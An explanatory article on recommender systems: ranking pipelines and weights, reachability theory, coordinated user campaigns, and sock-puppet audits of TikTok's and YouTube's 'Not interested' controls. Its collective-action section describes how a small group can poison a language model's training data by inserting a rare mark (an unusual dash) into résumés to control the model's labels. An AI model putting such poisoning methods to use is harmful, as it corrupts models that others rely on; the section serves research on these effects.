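# Changing recommender systems after deployment, and the limits of auditing them from outside

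## How recommender systems work, and what it means to change or audit one

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually based on predictions learned from past behaviour. Such systems fill TikTok's For You page, the Facebook feed, the queue of a music service and the front page of an online shop. The company that runs one, its operator, can change its code, settings and training, while everyone else mostly sees only its recommendations.

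That gap raises the questions of how far users and operators can change such a system once it is running, and what an auditor can establish without seeing its internals.

Users can shift their own feeds, though only partly and often not for long. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used software to make TikTok accounts watch a topic and then signal disinterest in it. The topic appeared less often in their feeds, but it dominated many of them again after the accounts resumed watching it. Operators can change almost everything, and some changes can take effect by the next time a user opens the app.

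An auditor who sees only a feed's outputs can establish how it treated particular accounts over a given period, and can use a well-controlled experiment to link a difference in treatment to a particular input. But the auditor usually can't see why that input made a difference, and the outputs don't guarantee that the feed will behave the same way next month.

### From a pool of items to a feed

Suppose someone uploads a cooking video. It has to pass several rounds of selection before it reaches the screen of a user who doesn't follow that person. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual sequence from company blogs, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Operators' more recent descriptions mostly match it.

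In the first stage, moderation, automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules or flag them for lower placement later, typically once for all users. The next stage, candidate retrieval, is a search that narrows the stock to hundreds or thousands of items. The stock can run to billions, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), so the search must use little computation per item and cannot examine any of them closely. A guide to feed design from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University divides the stock into items from accounts the user follows, items those accounts have engaged with, and items with no connection to the user. The cooking video has no connection, so it gets through only if it resembles things the user has watched.

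A larger model now takes each surviving candidate and predicts how likely this user is to act on it in various ways. LinkedIn's feed model, as *From Features to Transformers* describes it, *From Features to Transformers* (2025), predicts likes, comments, shares, votes, clicks and long pauses over a post. The system then multiplies each prediction by a number, the ranking weight for that action, and adds up the results:

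score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

A weight can be negative, for instance on the predicted chance that the user will ask to see fewer posts of this kind. Operators also add terms unrelated to the user's actions, such as a penalty for pages that look like advertising farms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives a practical reason for relying on predicted actions. An operator may care about revenue or user satisfaction, but neither provides a usable signal for deciding whether to show a particular video now, whereas likes and skips provide one for every item shown.

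The final steps are filtering and mixing. Filters remove duplicates and items the user has already seen, sometimes before scoring as well as after. A re-ranking step spreads out posts by the same author or on the same subject, and the system inserts advertisements. X's pipeline, which Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced through its published code, follows this general pattern and starts from about 1,700 posts. Staff can also intervene. Leaked TikTok documents describe "heating", in which the company pushes chosen videos into feeds until they reach a target number of views.

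*UniRec* (2026) uses logs from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou in which six stages cut the candidates from 8,000 to 3,000, 500, 100, 10 and finally 6. Somebody studying the feed from outside sees only the final 6, and can't tell from the screen what the other 7,994 were or at which stage each was removed.

Some operators have begun to fold these stages into one model. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Tikhonovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on the streaming service Yandex Music in which a single model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two rankers. That model still adds up its predictions with fixed weights. Kuaishou has gone further, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), with a model that generates recommendations directly in feeds with 400 million daily users. The purest version of that model appears to have no final weighted sum to adjust, so changing its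 priorities would probably have to be done through training.

### What a ranking weight does

Where a recommender system uses a weighted sum to rank posts, the operator can change the weights and have a surprisingly large effect on how two posts the model has assessed rank for the same user.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with the reply weight at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
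| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With both weights at 1, A leads by 0.12 to 0.10. If the operator raises the reply weight to 5, B leads by 0.30 to 0.20, even though nothing has been retrained and all four predictions are unchanged. B overtakes A once the reply weight, w, passes 5/3, where 0.10 + 0.02w equals 0.05 + 0.05w.

An outsider sees only that B has overtaken A. The company may have changed its policy by giving replies a higher weight. But the outsider would see the same result if both weights had stayed at 1 and the user's habits had changed. If the user had lately been replying to posts like B, B's predicted reply probability might have risen from 0.05 to 0.08, giving B a score of 0.13 against A's 0.12.

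### Vectors, histories and learned parameters

The cheap search at the retrieval stage works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. In the classic design that De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, explain, each user u has a vector p and each item i has a vector q, typically of 20 to 100 numbers, and the system estimates their fit by the inner product:

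s(u, i) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

With only two numbers per vector, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a video at (0.8, 0.2) score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A video at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18 for the same user. The system learns the dimensions from behaviour and nobody labels them, though a person might interpret the first as "cooking" and the second as "football". The now standard "two-tower" version uses one neural network to turn the system's data about a user into a vector and another to do the same for items. The system can then quickly find the items whose vectors are nearest to the user's.

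Two different things go into the user's vector, and a good deal of confusion about "training your algorithm" comes from running them together. The stored history is a record of what this user has watched, liked, skipped or bought. The learned parameters are the numbers inside the model, fitted to the behaviour of a great many users, that turn any history into a vector and a set of predictions. When somebody likes a cooking video, the system adds a line to that person's history. Their next feed may look different although every parameter is the same as before. (In the older designs the user's vector is itself a learned parameter, so there the line blurs.)

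Engineers can measure separately how much updating a model's parameters and refreshing its users' histories contribute. Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *X-split Argus*, froze the parameters of a model that ranks advertisements while they kept refreshing the users' histories. Its advantage over the existing system, 0.81% overall on their measure of prediction error, still shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. Another study of advertising, *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026), found that stale parameters did much more damage than stale user vectors. Fresh histories evidently do not make up for an old model. Both results come from advertising, so it is harder to say how fast a video feed would decay in the same way.

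A history contains two kinds of signal. An explicit signal is a deliberate statement of preference, such as pressing "Not interested". An implicit signal is behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as watching a video to the end or swiping it away. Implicit signals are far more plentiful, because every item shown produces one, but they are harder to interpret. Ploshkin and colleagues point out that a user who did not click an advertisement may never have seen it, and their model predicted better when trained to treat a missing click as slightly less than a definite rejection.

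### Four ways a feed can change

A feed can change because the user's inputs change, the operator sets new ranking weights or rules, retraining alters the model's parameters, or the pool of items changes.

Anyone with an account can steer a recommender system, which means changing what it recommends by giving it different inputs, without altering its code or settings. How soon steering works depends on how the operator handles users' histories. In the advertising system of Ploshkin and colleagues, the ranker receives recent events at the time of the request, while a daily job compresses the longer record, so one click can affect the ranking almost at once and then again, as part of the compressed record, from the next day. However, users' signals pass through parameters and weights that users cannot change. If the operator attaches a tiny negative weight to the predicted chance of a "Not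 interested" press, pressing the button will have little effect through that prediction, however accurate the prediction becomes.

The operator controls the ranking weights and rules, and a new value can take effect as soon as the servers load it, but choosing that value takes longer. Zhou, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) report in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* that manual tuning at the image-sharing site Pinterest often took weeks to months from idea to launch. They had a model choose one of 49 combinations of two weights for each request. Staff can now shift the balance between two goals by changing one setting.

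The *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a small language model at the shopping site Taobao that writes a separate recommender configuration for each user. The configuration sets which retrieval channels to run, how many candidates each may supply, which prediction models to call and how to weight their scores. Where no valid configuration exists, the engineers' shared defaults apply, and a master switch returns everybody to those defaults at once. In a system like this, there may be no single reply weight for an auditor to find. One user's could be 1 and another's 5 at the same time, and an auditor comparing their feeds could easily mistake that for a difference in the users' tastes.

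Retraining, which means fitting the learned parameters again on new data, is also the operator's decision, though users supply the data. Its pace varies enormously:

- Yandex Music's test model received an update every ten minutes, and had typically learned from events less than an hour old.
- Ploshkin and colleagues fine-tune their model daily, which leaves a gap of one to two days between the newest training data and the predictions.
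- Disney+ retrains the model that orders its homepage several times a week, according to *DRanker* (2026).
- Full retraining, for example for a new model design, can come at intervals of days or weeks in the scheme that *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) lays out.

Unlike steering, retraining can alter the feeds of people who have done nothing new. It can also change the effect of an existing weight. If a retrained model predicts that every reply is twice as likely as before, a reply weight of 5 has the effect that a weight of 10 used to have. Zhou and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem, in which operators refresh the ranking model often but leave the weights alone for long periods, so the weights become outdated.

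Creators and sellers add items to the pool, moderators remove them, users widen it by following accounts, and operators decide which sources retrieval may draw on. Where a feed consists mainly of posts from followed accounts, the pool changes with every visit, because most of the candidates have been posted since the last one. Changing the ranking weights cannot bring up an item that retrieval never fetched. The pool can also change without anyone intending to change the feed. An election or an earthquake can alter what millions of people see overnight while their habits, the weights and the parameters stay the same, so an audit that compares feeds before and after such an event has to separate its effects from those of changes to the algorithm.

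### Access, and why a feed is hard to query

How well an auditor can tell these changes apart depends on what the operator lets them see. The usual terms for levels of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). Black-box access lets an auditor only supply inputs and observe outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's parameters and internal computations. Outside-the-box access gives them surrounding documents, training data, settings and internal tests, as well as access to staff.

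An auditor needs both the prediction model and the settings to work out how a recommender system ranks posts, so white-box access to the model alone should not be treated as the highest level of access. In the example of posts A and B, an auditor with the whole prediction model could compute all four probabilities and still not know which post comes first, because the reply weight is a setting kept outside the model. An auditor with only the settings would know that replies count five times as much as likes, but not which posts that favours.

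Most outside auditors have neither. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, and notes that AI systems are generally well suited to it because they are easy to query repeatedly. This is true of a fixed classifier. An auditor can submit a loan application, change the applicant's age, resubmit it and compare the answers, and the first query does not affect the second.

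*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) models a feed as a function of the account attributes the platform can see and the account's whole history of items shown and actions taken. The function returns a probability distribution over what to show next, so even identical accounts can receive different items. The system partly shapes the history it uses, because users can only respond to what the feed has shown them. This creates a feedback loop in which recommendations shape behaviour, behaviour becomes history and later training data, and both shape the next recommendations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models this loop as repeated rounds of recommendation, choice and retraining, in which users also sometimes pick items the system did not suggest.

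The loop creates far too many possible inputs for an auditor to test. An account that can watch, skip or like each of 200 videos has 3²⁰⁰ possible sequences of responses, or roughly 10⁹⁵, even without counting the different videos each response would lead to. Testing also affects the recommendations being tested, because a test account has to respond to every video in some way, and even a skip is a signal. The auditor can't rewind the account to try a different response, although Kaplan and colleagues partly got around this by replaying one account's viewing history on fresh accounts.

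Recommender systems amplify chance differences between accounts. Two new accounts with the same settings may receive different first videos, and if one of them happens to get a cooking video and watches it, more cooking is likely to follow. By the end of the week, their feeds may differ a great deal for reasons unrelated to what the auditor is studying. An auditor who compares just one account registered as aged 25 with one registered as 55 therefore learns very little about the effect of age. The auditor needs many accounts in each group to separate that effect from the luck of the first few videos.

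## Theory: what one user or a group of users can make a recommender do

An auditor cannot test every way a user might respond to 200 videos. But if a recommender system is simple enough to write as equations, the auditor can analyze all possible responses at once. The auditor can even prove that an item will never reach the top of a user's feed whatever that user does, which no number of test accounts could establish.

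In the simplest models, a lone user can change only how the recommender represents that user, while its representations of items stay fixed. A coordinated group can change some of the item representations, because the operator learns them from users' data. In simulations, the group can be surprisingly small.

### What one user can reach

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, call an item reachable for a user if some allowed change to that user's ratings would make the system recommend it. The user might edit old ratings or rate whatever the system has just recommended. An item's score is again the inner product of its vector q and the user's vector p. The item vectors stay fixed, and when the ratings r change, the system refits only the user's vector:

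p = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀr

The rows of Q are the vectors of the items the user has rated, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that stops p from growing too large. The user can therefore change p only by changing r.

Now suppose there are three items the user hasn't seen: a cooking video A at (2, 0), a football video B at (0, 2), and C, a video of a footballer cooking, at (1, 1). For a user at (x, y), the items' scores are 2x, 2y and x + y.

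| User's vector | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

C's score is always the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. Even somebody who likes cooking and football equally, presumably C's ideal viewer, would give all three the same score.

In general, if the system recommends only the top-scoring item, an item can come first for some user vector exactly when it is at a corner of the convex hull of the item vectors. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around all the points. An item that isn't at a corner is a weighted average of other items, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the highest of them. C, for example, isn't at a corner because it lies on the straight line between A and B.

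If an item is in a corner position, some user vector would get it recommended, but the user still has to reach that vector by rating items. Dean and colleagues prove that a user can reach every such item if they can freely set at least as many ratings as the vectors have dimensions, provided the rated items' vectors point in independent directions. With 512 dimensions, the user would need 512 such ratings, and on a real site the ratings would also have to fit a scale such as one to five stars.

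Small changes to the set-up can get C recommended. If the app shows two items, the user at (1, 0) sees C. If that user has already watched A and the system filters it out, C ranks above B. Many models add a constant to each item's score, and a bonus of 0.5 for C would put it first for the user at (1, 1).

Dean and colleagues tested this with models trained on ratings of 10,681 films from the website MovieLens. They checked whether each model would recommend a film to a user whose vector was the same as the film's. Passing proves that a film is reachable, but a film that fails might still be reachable some other way, so the pass rates are lower bounds. For users who had seen fewer than 100 films, about 60% of films passed with 16 numbers per vector, and about 99% passed with 256 or 512. The films that failed tended to have fewer and lower ratings, and they will probably continue to get few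 ratings if the system never recommends them.

People with short rating histories could reach a greater share of films in smaller models than in larger ones. When users could react to only five new films, they could reach slightly more films if those five were chosen at random than if they were the five with the highest predicted ratings.

### What retraining and randomness change

Retraining can remove the limit on C by moving its vector. Suppose new data shift C to (1.2, 1.2) while A and B stay where they are. For the user at (1, 1), C now scores 2.4 and the others score 2. C ranks first for every user whose tastes for the two subjects are both positive and differ by a factor of less than 1.5.

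The operator can make C reachable without changing any current prediction. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, add a number to every vector, chosen so that all the item vectors have the same length. A becomes (2, 0, 0), B becomes (0, 2, 0) and C becomes (1, 1, √2). Every user starts with a zero in the new position, so all scores stay the same. But a user whose later ratings move them to (1, 1, 0.1) has a score of about 2.14 for C and 2 for A and B. The same method works for any model of this type if the user controls enough suitable ratings, so the operator doesn't have to make items unreachable to predict accurately.

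Many systems also leave something to chance. Curmei and colleagues study a rule that picks item i with probability

P(i) = exp(βsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βsⱼ)

where sᵢ is the item's score and a higher β means less randomness. They then compute the highest probability a user could achieve for each item. With the original three vectors, C's probability can never exceed one third, whatever the value of β. (The exponential terms for A and B multiply to the square of C's, so their average is at least as large as C's.) One third is also what C would get if the system ignored the scores altogether. Chance gives C some exposure, but the user can't raise it any further, whereas they could make A almost certain to appear.

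This method can help distinguish bias caused by a model from bias caused by its users' behaviour. On another MovieLens dataset, Curmei and colleagues compared each film's average rating with its average chance of being recommended. In a model that scores films by the user's ratings of similar films, the rank correlation was 0.95 before users acted and 0.94 when each film got the best chance users could give it by rating their next ten recommendations. Users of that model couldn't have undone its bias towards highly rated films. In a model based on vectors, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.57, so users' behaviour would partly explain any such bias.

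These best cases assume a user who knows the model's internals and chooses ratings optimally. Hardly any real user would find the right sequence of ratings, so showing that an item is unreachable is much more informative than showing that it is reachable.

### Users who act with the algorithm in mind

Real users do try to influence their recommendations, with whatever knowledge they have. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) contrast a naive user, who responds to each song in whatever way is most enjoyable at the time, with a strategic user, who chooses responses to get the most enjoyment from the whole series of recommendations. The strategic user may skip a song they like because they don't want twenty more like it.

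The researchers had 750 people use a music player they had built. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the system learned people's tastes. Those who read that the system mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. Only half of the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end, and the two halves differed on almost every measure of behaviour, which makes it less likely that people were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. In a survey afterwards, nearly half described behaving strategically on real platforms, and some said they kept separate accounts for different moods.

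A year earlier, *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) had predicted that strategic behaviour by users would be "relatively limited", if it existed at all. The experiment makes that hard to believe, although its participants had just read an account of the algorithm, which most people scrolling through a feed have not. It also tested only whether people adapt, not whether their tactics improve the recommendations they get.

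Strategic behaviour can also make it harder for operators to predict the effects of a change. If a company gives likes a higher ranking weight and users find out, they may start using the like button differently. Data collected under the old weight would then be a poor guide to what happens under the new one.

### What a group can do

One person's data make up a tiny share of what a large platform trains on, so a lone user can hardly move the item vectors. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, work out what happens when a fraction α of users change their data in a coordinated way. The company then trains on a mixture of the group's altered data, P*, and everyone's ordinary data, P₀:

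P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

One possible goal is to plant a signal. The group adds a rare mark to its data, such as an invisible watermark in its videos, and pairs it with a label such as "high quality". It succeeds if the trained model gives that label to other items carrying the mark. For a model that fits its training data perfectly, the success rate S satisfies

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark, and Δ is how much less likely the group's label is than the most likely label for marked items in ordinary data. If one item in 1,000 already has the mark and Δ is 1, its highest and worst value, a group of 1% can count on a success rate of about 90%. If the mark were rarer, a smaller group could achieve the same rate. In a 2024 revision, Hardt and colleagues corrected how the bound changes when the model fits less well.

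The experiments used a language model that tags freelancers' résumés with computing skills. The group altered fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés, inserting an unusual dash every 20 words and changing the labels, and gained consistent control over the model's output for résumés marked the same way. When it could change only the text, it needed to alter about 10% of the résumés with the target skill, and even then it couldn't reliably make that skill the model's top prediction.

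A group may not know in advance how many members it needs. In a test in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), the mathematical guarantee required about 10% of users, but just under 5% were enough in practice for nearly every label. A group that relies on the guarantee could therefore give up on a campaign that would have worked.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, study a system closer to a feed than résumé tagging is. They took a model that the streaming service Deezer has used to continue its users' playlists and trained it on playlists from Spotify. In their scenario, each fan adds the same new song to one playlist and changes nothing else. The model learns which songs tend to follow which, so the new song's position matters. The best strategy for small groups was to put it right after the rarest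 song in the playlist. Close to half of the songs in the data appear only once, so a single placement can make the new song the main continuation the model learns for one of them.

Amplification here means the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists the group altered. Multiplying amplification by the share of altered training playlists gives the song's actual reach.

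| Playlists altered | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the rarest song | Test playlists reached by the rarest-song strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 22.8 | about 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 16.4 | about 1.6% |
| 0.2% | 4.3 | 10.7 | about 2.1% |

Groups with as few as 60 playlists achieved an amplification of up to 25, but the song still reached only a small fraction of listeners. For larger groups, placing the song just before popular ones worked better. With 2% of playlists, this gave an amplification of about 10, which puts the song in recommendations for roughly a fifth of test playlists.

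The campaign did little harm to other music. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's appearances displaced a song that the listener would have wanted. The displaced songs ranged across all levels of popularity, with no sign that the losses were concentrated on any one artist. However, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that a star with many fans could use the same method to crowd out newcomers.

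Groups can also act on behalf of people outside them. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) models a system that summarises everybody's ratings with a limited number of patterns and discards the weakest. If a minority's tastes form weak patterns, the system predicts that they have no interest in niche items and shows them popular items they don't want. When enough majority users give one niche item a moderate rating, its pattern becomes strong enough for the system to keep, and the system starts recommending the item to the people who want it. The participants must rate it below their own favourites, or the system may start recommending it to them too. Under the conditions of the paper's theorem, nobody's recommendations get worse.

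In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, such a campaign improved recommendations for the niche readers it targeted, with little loss of accuracy overall. But it enlisted 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, far more than any real campaign could expect. Smaller efforts are evidently common, though. Of the 100 platform users Fedorova and colleagues surveyed, 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided something to influence other people's feeds.

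### How well the models fit real feeds

The geometry of reachability applies directly only to scores that are simple functions of a user's ratings. A modern ranker runs histories through neural networks and adds up several predictions, so an item's position in a convex hull doesn't determine its rank. The geometry is more relevant to candidate retrieval, which often uses inner products, but retrieval fetches hundreds of items at once, so an item like C is much more likely to be included. A neural network may also be unable to produce some user vectors whatever the user does, which would put more items out of reach. The playlist result doesn't depend on the simple model, since Deezer's model is a neural network.

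Dean and colleagues also analyse a single round with fixed item vectors. If an operator retrains continuously, other people's behaviour changes those vectors while the user is trying to get an item recommended, so the item may become reachable or unreachable.

A group can be effective without detailed knowledge of the system. The rarest-song strategy requires knowing which songs are rare in the training data, which the fans can't see. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner instead estimated rarity from play counts scraped from Spotify in 2024, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A group with 1% of playlists still achieved over 85% of the amplification it would have had with full information.

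The assumption that the operator does nothing in response is harder to defend. A company could notice the same unknown song in hundreds of playlists and discount it. None of these studies tested the strategies on a live service. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers a company that trains with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. Groups would presumably have to be larger to influence such a model. But operators won't always want to resist. In the model of Fedorova and colleagues, a company that cares about total engagement gains from the protest, because the protesters' extra ratings count as engagement.

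Rival groups may hinder a group's efforts more than the operator does. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) points out that the earlier studies assume a single group whose influence depends only on its size. If two groups of fans each put their own song after the same rare track, they compete for the same recommendations. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) offers a first theory of several groups acting at once, but it covers classifiers, so it doesn't yet show which group would win in a feed.

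Groups also have to persuade people to join. Hardt and colleagues suppose that each member loses c by taking part, and that outsiders still get a fraction γ of the benefit S. A self-interested user then gains by joining only if S is greater than c/(1 − γ). If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, S must be more than ten times c.

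## Experiments with simulated accounts: do feedback buttons change the feed?

Researchers often use simulated accounts, also known as sock puppets, to find out how a live feed responds to its users. Software runs these accounts, following a script to watch, skip and press buttons. A script can repeat one action 200 times without deviating, so researchers can test one kind of signal at a time.

Two experiments, one on TikTok and an older one on YouTube, found that pressing "Not interested" makes an unwanted topic much rarer. The TikTok experiment also had accounts go back to watching the topic, and in a third of its runs the topic became common again.

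### Cloned accounts

Kaplan and colleagues limited chance differences between accounts by building up a history on one account and copying it to several new ones. The copies start with the same record of videos watched and skipped, then behave differently. Comparing their feeds shows approximately how one user's feed would have changed if that user had reacted differently.

To check the method, the researchers had one account watch cooking videos, cloned it four times and set up three accounts with no history. They then looked at the next 200 recommendations for all eight accounts without registering any watches or skips, because these would have changed the feeds. The clones' feeds contained far more cooking than those of the new accounts. The amount of cooking did not differ significantly among the clones or between them and the original, although the clones didn't receive identical videos.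 The check covered only one topic and one original account.

Most earlier audits had used TikTok's website, although about two thirds of the platform's traffic comes from mobile devices. Kaplan and colleagues used the mobile app, where the "Not interested" button is in the "Share" menu or appears after a long press on the video.

### Three phases on TikTok

The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Each run had three phases of 200 videos per account. A language model classified each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags and creator's profile. The model's labels matched the majority view of four human raters about 95% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of cooking videos, so the true shares of cooking videos are probably somewhat higher than reported.

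In the first phase, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results and then moved to its For You feed. There it watched every video on that topic in full and skipped the others within two seconds. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of the feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Sports betting also reached 44.5% and fitness 38%, each compared with 1.5%.

The second phase tested signals of disinterest. Kaplan and colleagues first ran a smaller test with six clones of a cooking account, two for each kind of behaviour:

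| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 shown | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

Skipping cooking videos roughly halved the amount of cooking in the feed. The feedback button cut it by 84% with only about ten presses per account, to a level statistically no different from that of an account with no history of watching cooking. The script made accounts watch each cooking video before pressing the button, which sent a positive signal along with the negative one. Someone who presses the button straight away may get an even stronger effect.

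The 4.75% should be compared with the 30.5% for clones that kept watching, not the 44.5% from the first phase, because the clones inherited only what the original account had done in its feed, not the 25 videos it had watched from the search results.

In the fifteen main runs, both skipping and the button reduced the amount of the topic in the feed over time. The button did significantly better than skipping in three of the five cooking runs, three of the five fitness runs and four of the five betting runs, and the researchers found no statistical difference in the other five. None of these runs included clones that kept watching throughout the second phase, so only the smaller cooking test shows how much either signal reduced the topic compared with continuing to watch.

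In the third phase, each clone had a twin that had behaved the same way in the second phase. One twin resumed watching videos on the topic, while the other kept skipping them or pressing the button. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Earlier signal | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting | All runs |
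|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 11 of 15 |
| "Not interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 15 |

The button evidently gave better protection than skipping. Betting videos may have returned less often because there are fewer of them and TikTok restricts gambling content, though the experiment didn't test either explanation.

The topic may have partly returned even in runs where the researchers' test detected no relapse. With 200 videos per account, the test would count 40 topic videos against 20 as a relapse, but not 35 against 20. Chance differences can also look like effects, because the test treats every video as a separate draw, although recommendations depend on what the account has already seen and done, and because the third phase had only one account on each side of each comparison. The pattern across the five runs is therefore more convincing than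 any single result.

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026), an article from the researchers' own university, reported that unwanted topics may reappear within minutes after a user stops pressing the button. The article omits that the accounts had started watching those topics again. No clone stopped pressing the button and skipped the videos instead, so the experiment can't show whether the effect wears off by itself.

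### Staining and scrubbing on YouTube

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) compared a wider range of actions. They used 140 simulated accounts in August 2022, so their results describe YouTube as it was then. Each account had one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the American political right.

In the "stain" phase, an account watched 40 videos from channels on its topic, for up to 30 minutes each. In the "scrub" phase, it repeated one action 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage, and the top ten beside a playing video, before and after each phase.

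Staining raised the topics' shares of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%. Some of the new recommendations came from channels the accounts had never watched. This was especially common for the political left, where such channels supplied 26% of the homepage and channels the accounts had watched supplied only 2%.

The scrubbing actions had very different effects on the homepage:

| Action repeated in the scrub phase | Average change in the topic's share | Topics with a significant fall |
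|---|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" on a recommendation | −88% | 4 of 4 |
| Delete a watched video from the history | −77% | 3 of 4 |
| Press "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 4 of 4 |
| Dislike a video watched earlier | −45% | 2 of 4 |
| Watch politically neutral news | −38% | 2 of 4 |
| Open a recommended video and dislike it | −30% | 2 of 4 |
| Only refresh the homepage | +32% | 0 of 4 |

These averages are rough, because each combination of action and topic had only five accounts and thus about 50 homepage recommendations at each point. The results also differed widely between topics. Deleting the history removed alt-right and political-left recommendations from the homepage completely, but reduced antitheist ones only from 32% to 24%.

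"Don't recommend channel" removed almost all recommendations from the channels on which the accounts had pressed it, but other channels on the same topic still filled between 16% and 24% of the homepage. "Not interested" also reduced recommendations from similar channels that the accounts hadn't marked, so it was better at reducing recommendations on a topic.

No action produced a significant change in the recommendations beside a playing video. The researchers had loaded the same video on the unwanted topic each time, and these recommendations seem to depend more on that video than on what the account did earlier. Liu and colleagues compare this with a 2021 audit by Tomlein and colleagues, in which such recommendations did change. Tomlein's team had played a video promoting a conspiracy theory before the intervention and one debunking it afterwards. The buttons are therefore unlikely to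 help a user get rid of a topic while a video about that topic is playing.

### How the two experiments compare

The headline figures of 84% for TikTok and 88% for YouTube come from different kinds of comparison. The TikTok figure compares accounts that pressed the button with accounts that kept watching over the same period, while the YouTube figure compares the same accounts before and after. A YouTube comparison closer to TikTok's is between accounts that pressed "Not interested" and accounts that only refreshed the homepage. At the end, the unwanted topic filled an average of 34% of the homepage for accounts that only refreshed and 3.5% for those that pressed the button, about 90% less.

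Ignoring a topic worked on TikTok but not on YouTube, probably because TikTok shows one video at a time. Quickly skipping a TikTok video is a fairly clear response to it, whereas not clicking a YouTube thumbnail is ambiguous. Even on TikTok, skipping may do less for ordinary users than for simulated accounts. A researcher interviewed by the University of Washington (2024) reported that, in real users' data, scrolling past videos faster seemed to affect the algorithm less than other behaviour did. Real people probably skip much less systematically than a script does.

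Cloning accounts made the groups in the TikTok experiment more comparable at the start. In the YouTube experiment, the groups testing different actions had watched the same alt-right videos, but the topic's share of their homepages before scrubbing still ranged from 12% to 28%. The YouTube experiment also couldn't detect whether a topic returned after scrubbing, because the researchers cleared each account's activity at the end of that phase.

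### Why a button that works can still disappoint

A significance test shows whether chance alone could easily have produced a difference, not whether the user would be satisfied with what remains. In the TikTok cooking test, skipping had a clear effect, but roughly one video in six was still about cooking. With the button, it was about one in 21. That might be fine for someone who is tired of recipes, but someone trying to stop gambling could find even a few betting videos too many.

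Statistical significance can also be a poor guide to the size of an effect. On YouTube, disliking watched videos cut the alt-right's share of the homepage from 20% to 4%, but this fall wasn't significant. Using "Don't recommend channel" cut the political right's share from 36% to 24%, a smaller fall that was significant.

A user may also expect the button to ban a topic, but it only makes the feed less personal. In the first phase on TikTok, 8.5% of the videos shown to an account that had shown no interest in cooking were cooking videos. A button that perfectly cancelled the effect of a user's viewing history would still leave that background level. Kaplan and colleagues therefore stress that their results don't contradict users who say the button didn't work for them.

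Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults about YouTube's controls and weighted the answers to represent adult YouTube users in the US. The usage figures below cover people who had received unwanted recommendations and knew about the button. The ratings cover only the people in that group who had used the button to deal with unwanted recommendations.

| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Average rating out of 5 |
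|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.52 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.42 |
| Delete from history | 51% | 54% | 3.76 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.10 |

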